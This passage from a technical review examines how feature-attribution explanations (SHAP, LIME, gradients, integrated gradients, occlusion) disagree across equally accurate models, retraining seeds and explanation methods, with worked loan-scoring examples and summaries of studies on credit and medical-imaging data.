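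A change of sign is more serious. An applicant might be told that their existing credit lines counted against them when an equally good model would have counted those lines in their favour. This happened in 6.6 to 46.6 percent of comparisons among the top 36, but in 0.2 to 7.9 percent when only the seed changed. Brunet and colleagues describe the gap as roughly a factor of ten, though it ranges from about two on Give Me Some Credit to 65 on Safe Driver. A new seed mostly changes which features are listed, while changing the model type, settings and training sample is much more likely to change whether a feature counts for or against the applicant.

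These averages include pairs of models that would have made different decisions, but there are too few such pairs to explain the results. With a threshold that accepts half of the applicants, two models disagreed on 4.35 to 12.7 percent of decisions. In the setting with the least disagreement about reasons, 35.6 percent of comparisons had a different top three. Even if 12.7 percent of all comparisons in that setting had conflicting decisions, and all of those also had conflicting reasons, about 26 percent of the comparisons with the same decision would still have had a different top three.

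Models that differed only in their random seed gave one cardholder in the UCI data similar risk scores. A record of past repayment was among the five main reasons in some models, but in others it pushed the score in the opposite direction.

### Same score, different attributions

An applicant's score is the value of the model's function at one point. A feature attribution depends on the function's shape around that point, because it compares the applicant with people who have other values. With two features and a single baseline $r$, the Shapley value of the first feature is

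$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, r_2) - f(r_1, r_2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, x_2) - f(r_1, x_2)\bigr]$$

The applicant's score is $f(x_1, x_2)$, and the baseline's is $f(r_1, r_2)$. The other two scores belong to hybrids, such as a person with the applicant's income and the baseline's savings. If two models give the same score to the applicant and the same score to the baseline, completeness means their attributions add up to the same total. How that total is divided among the features depends on the hybrids' scores, and the three loan rules differed in those scores. With ten features there can be 1,022 hybrids.

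Testing the models for accuracy does little to prevent this. As in the loan example, correlated features make the hybrids rare among real people, so two models can score the hybrids very differently with almost no loss of accuracy.

Brunet and colleagues distinguish three things that can vary near an applicant: the score, the gradient and the position of the nearest decision boundary. Any one of them can change while the others stay the same. In a demonstration with two features, they trained 200 neural networks that differed only in seed and kept the best 3 percent, all between 93.3 and 93.6 percent accurate. For one selected input, these networks gave nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

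The position of the boundary matters to an applicant who asks what to change, because someone who reaches the target implied by one model may still be on the wrong side of another model's boundary. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which advice derived from one good model often failed under others.

### When a reason changes sign

Brunet and colleagues worked out exactly when explanations of linear models can contradict each other. They analysed ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features and adds a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for large weights. If every feature averages zero across applicants, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is $\phi_k = \theta_k x_k$, as in the loan example. For a given applicant, it therefore changes sign exactly when the weight $\theta_k$ does.

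If the features are independent, the weights on feature $k$ in the Rashomon set fill an interval centred on the best-fitting weight $\theta^*_k$, with width

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_{k,n}^2 + \alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of past cases and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The sign can flip if this interval includes zero on its way from negative to positive weights. That is most likely for a feature whose best weight is already small, or one that varies little from person to person. A stronger penalty narrows the interval.

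Correlation widens it. To see why, take two standardised features with correlation $r$ and no penalty, and start from the best-fitting weights. Changing the first weight by $u$ and the second by $v$ adds

$$u^2 + v^2 + 2ruv$$

to the mean squared error. For any given $u$, the cheapest response is to set $v = -ru$, so that the second feature makes up for as much of the change as it can. The added error is then only $u^2(1 - r^2)$, and the first weight can move in either direction by up to

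$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - r^2}}$$

before the model leaves the Rashomon set. A correlation of 0.5 makes the interval 15 percent wider than it would be for independent features. A correlation of 0.8 makes it two-thirds wider, and at 0.95 it is more than three times as wide. In the loan example, a tolerance of 0.2 would let the weight on income range from −0.43 to 2.43, so a few near-best rules would count a higher income against the applicant and lean on savings to compensate. Without the correlation, the weight would stay between 0.55 and 1.45.

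Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give exact limits of this kind for any number of features, and for models that add up a curve for each feature instead of a straight line. They also show that dropping correlated features doesn't remove every contradiction. Before fitting models to the prices of 1,446 houses, they kept only one feature from each strongly correlated pair. The cheapest house had no garage, which seemed clearly to lower its predicted price, but the models in the Rashomon set differed on whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Their predictions for the house also ranged from \$40,000 to \$83,000, so this example doesn't show models giving conflicting reasons for the same prediction.

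Correlated features can also make feature rankings unstable in tree-based models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation is typically about 0.7 to 0.85 in size. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. However, these rankings reflect a feature's average importance across everyone, and the explanation for a particular applicant could be more or less stable.

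### Confident scores with unstable reasons

A lender might hope to spot unstable explanations by checking whether its candidate models disagree about the applicant's score. Brunet and colleagues tested this with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty in a prediction that comes from not knowing which model is right. For $n$ models that give an applicant the probabilities $f_1(x), \dots, f_n(x)$, it is

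$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\bigl(f_i(x)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is highest for a probability of one half and zero for a certain outcome. If two models both give a 50 percent risk, the result is zero, because they agree that the outcome is a toss-up. If one gives 10 percent and the other 90, it is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

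They compared this uncertainty with the share of top-five features that two explanations had in common with the same sign. If uncertainty were a useful warning of conflicting explanations, the correlation would be strongly negative. On the UCI and Safe Driver data, the rank correlation was close to zero, between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so uncertainty gave some warning there. Given these mixed results, a lender can't assume that explanations for an applicant will agree just because the score has low uncertainty.

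### What later studies add

The basic finding has held up. Ganesh and colleagues cite eight studies from 2023 and 2024 that found conflicting feature attributions among equally good models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models on each of 81 datasets and reports that SHAP ranks some features very differently from one model to the next. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes the same problem with 10,000 simulated credit scores generated by a known formula. Several models predicted the scores with low error, but SHAP ranked the features differently across those models.

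*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations only where both models predicted the same class, which Brunet and colleagues had not done. The researchers trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets, about beans, breast tumours and radar signals, and varied only the initial weights. The networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable, but their attributions differed greatly in most comparisons. None of the datasets concerned lending, and the study accepted networks up to 5 percent less accurate than the best one.

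Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, also held the prediction fixed, but compared different types of model. The study covers 24 datasets, including credit data and COMPAS, with four tree-based models and logistic regression on each. All five models predicted the same outcome for 68 percent of test cases on average. In those cases:

- 35.4 percent of model pairs ranked the features in substantially different orders, with a rank correlation below 0.5.
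- 76.8 percent of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8 percent had none of the three in common.
- The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

For COMPAS defendants whom both XGBoost (a popular tree-based method) and logistic regression rated high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression.

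Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement and that chance in training does not. The evidence for ruling out chance is weak. In the key test, two XGBoost models trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost makes no random draws under its default settings, so the two models were identical. Neural networks do depend on the seed, and 34.4 percent of neural network pairs disagreed substantially, not far below the 40 to 49 percent for pairs of different model types. The models were also only roughly equal in accuracy, with logistic regression averaging 79 percent and the tree-based models about 82. Attributions for trees and for logistic regression came from different SHAP tools, which may account for part of the gap. The gap in rank correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.08 when LIME was used on five of the datasets.

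More training data seems to bring models' explanations closer together, within limits. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained three well-performing models for each of five datasets on larger and larger samples, and compared their SHAP values with the average from the largest sample. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied a lot. They converged as the samples grew on COMPAS, diabetes and heart disease data. Some of this convergence results from the method, because the average included the SHAP values of the models trained on the largest sample. The German credit data, the only lending dataset of the five, showed no significant trend, but the models trained on it predicted little better than chance. Poiret and colleagues tested no neural networks.

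Thackshanaramana argues that the gap in attributions between model types would remain even with unlimited data. If the effect of debt depends on the size of the loan, a tree-based model can learn this and a linear model can't. This is true, but with enough data the tree-based model should usually become more accurate too. The linear model would then stay in the Rashomon set only if the tolerance were wide enough.

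### Should the reasons change when the model does?

All these results may reflect well on SHAP. If one model relies on income and another on savings, their explanations ought to differ, and a method that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about at least one. Brunet and colleagues accept that sensitivity to the model may indicate a high-fidelity explanation. American credit rules support the same view. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes official commentary that the reasons a lender gives for a refusal from a credit scoring system must "relate only to those factors actually scored."

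This is a good answer to anyone who thinks disagreement between models proves that the explanations are inaccurate. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what the deployed model did, not what other models would have done.

An accurate explanation may still mislead an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Suppose a refusal letter correctly gives low savings as the main reason, and the applicant spends a year saving. If the lender has retrained its model in the meantime, even with the same data and settings, income may now matter more. The letter was accurate, but the advice the applicant drew from it depended on the random seed used in training. Brunet and colleagues warn that explanations may be of little value, or even harmful, unless the user has some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use. They want lenders to state exactly what an explanation covers.

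## Attribution maps from neural networks retrained with a different random seed

When a lender retrains a neural network, the random seed usually controls three things:

- **Initial weights.** Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them step by step.
- **The order of the data.** The training program shuffles the past cases, splits them into small groups called mini-batches, and adjusts the weights after each group.
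- **Dropout.** Many programs switch off a random selection of neurons at each step, so that the output doesn't depend too much on any one of them.

When Brunet and colleagues changed the initial weights and the data order together, the main reasons given for the decision about an applicant often changed. Other experiments vary one at a time, and some use predictions about images, which are explained with attribution maps.

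### Same decisions, different gradients

Training does much more to fix the class that a network gives each past case than to fix the gradient around it.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that a classifier's decisions put almost no limit on its gradient. For any yes-or-no classifier $H$ and any function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and made up of smooth pieces, there is another classifier that makes the same decision as $H$ on every input. Its score has the same gradient as $g$ everywhere outside an arbitrarily narrow band around $H$'s decision boundary.

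To construct the new score, they shift $g$ up wherever $H$ answers yes and down wherever it answers no:

$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{if } H(x) = 1 \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{if } H(x) = -1 \end{cases}$$

Here $\inf g$ and $\sup g$ are the lower and upper limits of $g$, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The score is at least $c$ in the yes regions and at most $-c$ in the no regions, so its sign always matches $H$. Adding a constant to $g$ doesn't change its gradient, so the score has the same gradient as $g$. But the score jumps at the boundary, so within a distance of $\varepsilon/2$ from it, Black and colleagues multiply the score by $2d(x)/\varepsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The score then approaches zero continuously from both sides.

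Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debt is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignores savings. Let $g$ be minus the applicant's savings, on the same scale, and let $c$ be 0.1. The new score is 1.1 minus savings for refused applicants and −0.1 minus savings for accepted ones, so it refuses the same people. Away from the boundary, its gradient is 0 for debt and −1 for savings. A gradient explanation would therefore attribute a refusal entirely to savings, although no amount of savings would reverse it.

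Other methods can avoid this problem. For example, if the baseline is a person with the same savings and no debt, integrated gradients assigns the whole 1.2 difference in score to debt, because the path crosses the boundary. Under the theorem, the two scores can also differ as long as the decisions match, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such an odd function.

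### Which part of the seed matters most

Apicella and colleagues tried to separate the effects of initial weights, data order and dropout in networks trained in the ordinary way. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters with 617 acoustic features, handwritten digits on an 8-by-8 grid, and waveforms with 21 features) and two sets of small images (clothing in Fashion-MNIST and ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10). For each dataset and each of four mini-batch sizes, they trained four pools of 100 networks, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 networks. The networks in a pool differed only in initial weights, only in data order, only in dropout, or in all three.

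They kept the near-best networks from each pool, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They compared two networks' maps only on inputs where both predicted the same class. This condition matters for CIFAR-10 because, for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the kept networks predicted different classes.

They computed the maps with gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last of these starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, working backwards until it reaches the input. If $I_k(a)$ and $I_k(b)$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the highest attributions in two maps, the overlap is

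$$\frac{|I_k(a) \cap I_k(b)|}{k}$$

They set $k$ to 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent of the features.

On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally had the least overlap in the features marked as important. The overlap was higher between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. It also tended to be low when all three varied, so the initial weights probably cause much of the conflict that a new seed produces. The pattern was broadly the same for all four attribution methods.

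On the images, the source of variation made much less difference. Widening the tolerance also barely changed the overlap there, so including slightly weaker networks can't explain the conflicts. Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks may learn similar simple visual features whatever the seed, and that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10 percent there contains about 307 values. The second suggestion seems mistaken, since two random selections of 10 percent share 10 percent of their members on average, however many features there are.

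Apicella and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison between tables and images. They used small fully connected networks for the tables and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for the images, so either the type of network or the type of data could explain the difference. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also a hundred times smaller for the tables, so those networks may have stayed closer to their initial weights.

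Attributions can depend heavily on the seed in extreme cases where training barely changes the weights. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, Victor (2026) trained networks to recognise heat stress in coral from 13 samples with 90,579 measurements each, and used gradients to select the most important measurements. With different seeds, the selections overlapped little more than chance, scoring 0.00 to 0.06 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Networks with the same initial weights but different training samples scored higher, at 0.13 to 0.30. Victor computed the gradients after only 20 small training steps and concludes that they mainly reflected the initial weights. The selections were averaged over all the training samples, so they do not explain a single decision.

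### How much the explanations overlap

To measure the size of the effect, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, changing only the initial weights. They compared the gradients from pairs of these networks for the same case and, as a baseline, the gradients from one network for two different cases. In a second experiment, they changed the training data by a single case instead of the initial weights.

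The table shows the average overlap between the top five features.

| Dataset | Same case, new initial weights | Same case, one training case changed | Two different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure (brain-wave recordings) | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 26% | 57% | 0% |
| German Credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Colon (tissue images) | 63% | 61% | 0% |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 67% | 92% | 37% |
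| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 83% | 89% | 46% |

The seizure networks were almost 98 percent accurate, but two of them shared only 12 percent of their top five features for the same recording. A single network's explanations of two different recordings overlapped slightly more than that. Neighbouring readings of a brain wave carry similar information, which may be why the top five change so easily.

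On German Credit, two networks shared between one and two of their top five features. The dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and for 57 percent of those in the test set, at least one pair of networks gave conflicting predictions, compared with 10 percent or less on the other datasets. Black and colleagues did not limit the comparison to networks that agreed, so conflicting predictions may explain some of the low overlap.

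The explanations for the Adult and Taiwanese Credit datasets were fairly stable, but part of this stability has little to do with the individual. Two different Taiwanese applicants shared 55 percent of their top five features under a single network, probably because a few features matter for almost everyone.

The colon networks also agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their whole maps. They all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so they shared most of their initial weights. This probably helped, given what Apicella and colleagues found with tabular data. The Fashion-MNIST networks did not start from shared weights. Two networks' maps of the same garment had a correlation of 0.61, which made them only as similar as one network's maps of two different garments.

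### Earlier evidence from X-rays and text

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured stability in another way. They collected explanations from two networks and trained a simple classifier to tell which network each explanation came from. If the classifier is right a fraction $M$ of the time, the consistency of the two networks is

$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

The score is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right. Watson and colleagues averaged the score over pairs of networks that differed in random seed, data order or dropout rate.

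Single networks trained to recognise handwritten digits were 95 to 99 percent accurate, but their SHAP explanations had a consistency between 0 and 0.07. Networks trained to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays scored 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. Support vector machines, an older type of model whose training involves far less randomness, scored 0.94 on the digits.

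This measure is very sensitive. If one network always gives slightly higher attributions to a corner of the image, the classifier can identify that network every time from this difference. Two networks can therefore have a consistency of 0 even if they highlight the same parts of a digit. Watson and colleagues also compared the networks layer by layer. In digit networks with different seeds, the final layers were very similar but the convolutional layers were not. This could explain how the networks produce similar outputs but different maps.

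In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) separately trained two networks with the same InceptionV3 design to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The two networks' maps differed considerably with every attribution method tested.

Apicella and colleagues cite work by Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), which found that language models that classify journalism could give substantially different explanations for the same text when their settings differed, even if they performed similarly.

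### When a map ought to change

These experiments are easily confused with a well-known test of attribution methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether its maps changed. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what it learned. In a second version, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

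Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was gone.

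An attribution map fails the sanity check if it stays the same after the network's learned weights are randomized. When a network is retrained with a new seed, both versions have learned the task, so their maps may rightly differ or agree. An edge detector's maps would overlap perfectly across seeds because they depend only on the input image, but they would explain nothing about any of the networks. Stability across seeds is therefore useful only in a method that responds to the weights.

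Grad-CAM did well in both respects in the pneumonia study. Arun and colleagues found that its maps changed the most when they randomised the weights, yet were the most alike between two trained networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. Plain gradients did not degrade much under randomisation, contrary to what Adebayo and colleagues found, so the result of a sanity check may depend on the data and how researchers measure the change.

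### Is the conflict in the networks or the method?

Watson and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from the networks. They measured the quality of their explanations with standard tests and found that it was only weakly related to consistency. They argue that if the explanations describe the networks correctly, the networks themselves must differ.

Methods that make no random draws, such as gradients and occlusion, always return the same map for the same network, input and settings. If two networks get different maps under the same settings, they must compute different functions. But the method still affects how large the difference looks. In the debt example, gradients would show a complete conflict between the odd model and an ordinary one whose score depends only on debt, while integrated gradients with the no-debt baseline would show none.

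In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that researchers shouldn't call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. For each of three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, they compared attribution maps from before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training that also adjusts the network's earlier layers. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

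Stability was measured as the area that both maps highlighted divided by the area that at least one of them highlighted. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are methods related to Grad-CAM.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network according to LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 according to Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last with both, so the ranking did not reverse completely, although Elangovan and Ting say in one place that it did. They compared stages of training rather than seeds, and the networks became more accurate between the two stages, so some change in the maps was to be expected. Their general point still applies to seeds, because a study that uses only one attribution method can't show whether its ranking of networks would hold under another.

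By this standard, the finding that initial weights matter most for tabular data is fairly solid, since it held for four methods, including occlusion, which doesn't use gradients. But Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently internally.

### Stable averages

Summaries over many images can be stable even when single maps are not. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, looked for networks that take shortcuts, such as using signs of a person's gender to predict hair colour. They divided each Grad-CAM map into blocks, ranked the blocks by average attribution, and took each block's median rank over the test images. They then compared the hair-colour network's ranking with the ranking from a network trained to recognise gender. A strong correlation, after allowing for the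 correlation expected from a network trained on balanced data, suggests a shortcut.

These correlations stayed steady when Achara and colleagues retrained the networks with new seeds, although they accept that individual maps can vary. This stability is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what a network generally relies on than to a patient who wants to know about one scan. In Black and colleagues' experiments, averaging over several networks in an ensemble gave more consistent attributions than using a single network.

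## Different explanation methods applied to the same model

A lender that never retrains its model can still produce conflicting explanations of one decision by changing the explanation method. A small variation on the loan model shows that this takes no error and no randomness. Let the risk score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

where $x_1$ is again the applicant's debt and $x_2$ the size of the loan. The applicant is at $(1, 1)$ and has a score of 1, so the lender refuses the loan. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, where the score is 0.

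- **Gradient.** The two slopes are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ they equal 1 and 2, so the attributions are $(1, 2)$.
- **Integrated gradients.** On the straight walk from the baseline, both features equal $\alpha$, so the slopes are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$. Their averages as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 are $(1/3, 2/3)$.
- **Shapley values.** If debt arrives first, the score stays at $f(1, 0) = 0$, and loan size then raises it to 1. If loan size arrives first, the score stays at $f(0, 1) = 0$, and debt raises it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.
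- **Occlusion.** Setting debt to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does setting loan size to 0. The attributions are $(1, 1)$.

Loan size is the main reason for the refusal according to the gradient and integrated gradients, but it ties with debt according to Shapley values and occlusion. Each pair of numbers is exactly what the method's formula gives for this model and this applicant, so the disagreement does not come from a calculation error.

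The ties arise because occlusion and Shapley values use the score only at the four corners, where each feature is either 0 or 1. There, $x_1x_2^2$ equals $x_1x_2$, so both methods give the same attributions as for the original loan model. The gradient and integrated gradients depend on the function's slope, which changes when $x_2$ is squared.

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022, revised 2024) by asking 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. The participants worked at three American technology and financial companies and used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84 percent) had often run into disagreements. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists for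 explainable machine learning, so the figures describe people who specialise in explanations rather than data scientists in general.

Nearly all of them (24 of 25) thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods give the following attributions for one applicant:

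| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, +0.5 | Debt, +0.6 |
| 2 | Age, +0.4 | Age, −0.3 |
| 3 | Savings, −0.3 | Income, −0.2 |
| 4 | Income, −0.2 | Savings, −0.1 |

With $k = 4$, the measures are:

- **Feature agreement**, the share of the top $k$ features that both lists contain. Here it is 1.
- **Sign agreement**, the share that both lists contain with the same sign. It is 0.75, because age changes sign.
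- **Rank agreement**, the share that both lists put in the same position. It is 0.5, because savings and income swap places.
- **Signed rank agreement**, the share with the same position and the same sign. Only debt qualifies, so it is 0.25.
- **Rank correlation**, Spearman's coefficient for the order of a chosen set of features. For these four it is 0.8.
- **Pairwise rank agreement**, the share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order. It is 5/6.

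The same two explanations can therefore score anywhere from 0.25 to 1 depending on the measure of agreement, so a statement that two methods "agree 80 percent of the time" means little without the name of the measure.

Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on six kinds of model. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over random points near the input). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network on each of two tabular datasets, COMPAS with seven features and German Credit with 20. The tree-based models have no gradients, so only LIME and Kernel SHAP apply to them. The other two models were a text network that sorted news sentences by topic and ResNet-18, which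 classified photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so run-to-run variation should explain little of the result.

For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement appeared better, but high scores are easy to get here because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would share 71 percent of their features on average, just under the 75 percent that the study treats as the line between trivial and non-trivial disagreement.

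On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. This measure is strict because it counts a word that moves from third to fourth place as a complete miss. In a sentence of about 44 words, two random orderings would agree on roughly 2 percent of positions. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.113.

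Agreement was both highest and lowest on the images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which attributed the label to whole regions of a photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Agreement may therefore depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides the input, although the two pairs also used different methods.

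Explanation methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complicated models are harder to explain correctly, so different methods may produce different false explanations. But methods can conflict even on a linear model. If the score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the applicant has values $(1, 5)$, the gradient is $(2, 1)$, while gradient × input is $(2, 5)$. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, although both describe the model exactly.

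### How data scientists chose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. In 68 percent of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had selected the cases and, according to their main account, did so to show strong disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree.

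The more useful result is what people did next. When they saw a disagreement that involved Kernel SHAP, they chose it 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for gradient × input. They answered "it depends" in 38 percent of cases. Their reasons for preferring a method fell mostly into three groups:

- The method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33 percent).
- The explanation matched their intuition (32 percent).
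- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent).

Choosing between explanations by intuition largely defeats the purpose of explaining the model. A developer who believes that prior convictions drive the score will pick the explanation that ranks them first, and won't find out if the network relies on something else. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have missed that sign.

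In Krishna and colleagues' study, 14 of the 19 participants who described their own work had encountered disagreements between explanation methods. Seven of them settled these disagreements with a personal rule of thumb, such as using the method with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to do so, and only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The study's widely quoted figure of 86 percent for people who use ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

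Practice does not seem to have become more uniform since. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explanation research, reports a survey of practitioners that found 16 feature attribution techniques in use and 44.1 percent of respondents unable to say how to check an explanation's quality.

### Later comparisons

Krishna and colleagues tested only a handful of models, so the pattern of disagreement might have been specific to those. Müller and colleagues checked this with five of the same methods on 250 of their tabular networks and 20 text networks. For each network, they ranked the ten possible pairs of methods by how similar their explanations were. The rankings were moderately similar across networks, with an average Kendall correlation of about 0.65 when the researchers compared methods by overlap in the top features. But the rankings still varied a lot, and no pair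 of methods disagreed most on every dataset and measure, so a developer can't reliably predict from one network which methods will conflict on the next.

How similar two methods appeared also depended on the measure. On the breast tumour data, the gradient and integrated gradients typically had the least overlap in top features of any pair, but they were the second most similar pair by Euclidean distance, which compares the attribution values themselves. This is likely because Euclidean distance is sensitive to size, and the gradient-based attributions stayed within a narrow range while those of LIME and Kernel SHAP could be much larger.

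Two studies from 2026 suggest that SHAP and LIME agree more on which features matter in credit data than on how much they matter. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features. They ranked those eight quite differently, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43, which is not statistically significant for so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. SHAP rankings for five different models were more similar, with a correlation of 0.78, so in this case the choice of method affected the rankings more than the choice of model. These rankings summarise the whole dataset, and explanations of single decisions could agree more or less closely.

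*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, also finds partial agreement. TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models), LIME and Kernel SHAP led to the same conclusions about loan duration, credit amount, having no checking account and having little savings. They agreed less about age. All three gave the youngest applicants positive attributions, but for several older age groups TreeSHAP and LIME gave negative attributions while Kernel SHAP gave values closer to zero. The difference between TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP seems odd at first sight, because both compute Shapley values.

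### Three choices behind every removal method

The framework that Covert, Lundberg and Lee set out in *Explaining by Removing* can trace such differences to the three choices that define a removal method. For six well-known methods, the choices are:

| Method | How it removes a feature | What it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | The prediction | The effect of removing that feature alone |
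| RISE | Sets it to zero | The prediction | The average prediction when the feature is present |
| LIME (tabular data) | Draws a replacement value | The prediction | The coefficients of a fitted additive model |
| Kernel SHAP | Draws values from other cases, ignoring correlations | The prediction | The Shapley value |
| TreeSHAP | Uses the distribution of cases recorded in the tree | The prediction | The Shapley value |
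| LossSHAP | Draws values that fit the features still present | The error of the prediction | The Shapley value |

The choices are independent, so a developer can mix them freely. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. A developer can also find the source of a disagreement by changing one choice at a time. In the worked example, occlusion and Shapley values removed features in the same way and measured the same score, so the difference between $(1, 1)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ comes entirely from the choice of summary.

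Two methods can assign opposite signs to the same feature if one explains the model's prediction and the other explains the prediction's error. Suppose high debt raises an applicant's risk score. Debt then lowers the error if the applicant would have defaulted and raises it if the applicant would have repaid. An attribution based on error therefore depends on the outcome, which the lender never observes for an applicant it has refused.

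The framework doesn't cover everything. The gradient removes nothing, and integrated gradients depend on scores between the corners, so neither appears among the 26 methods. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for groups of cases where explanations agree, adds a further source of conflict: how a method credits interactions. Its example is the function

$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

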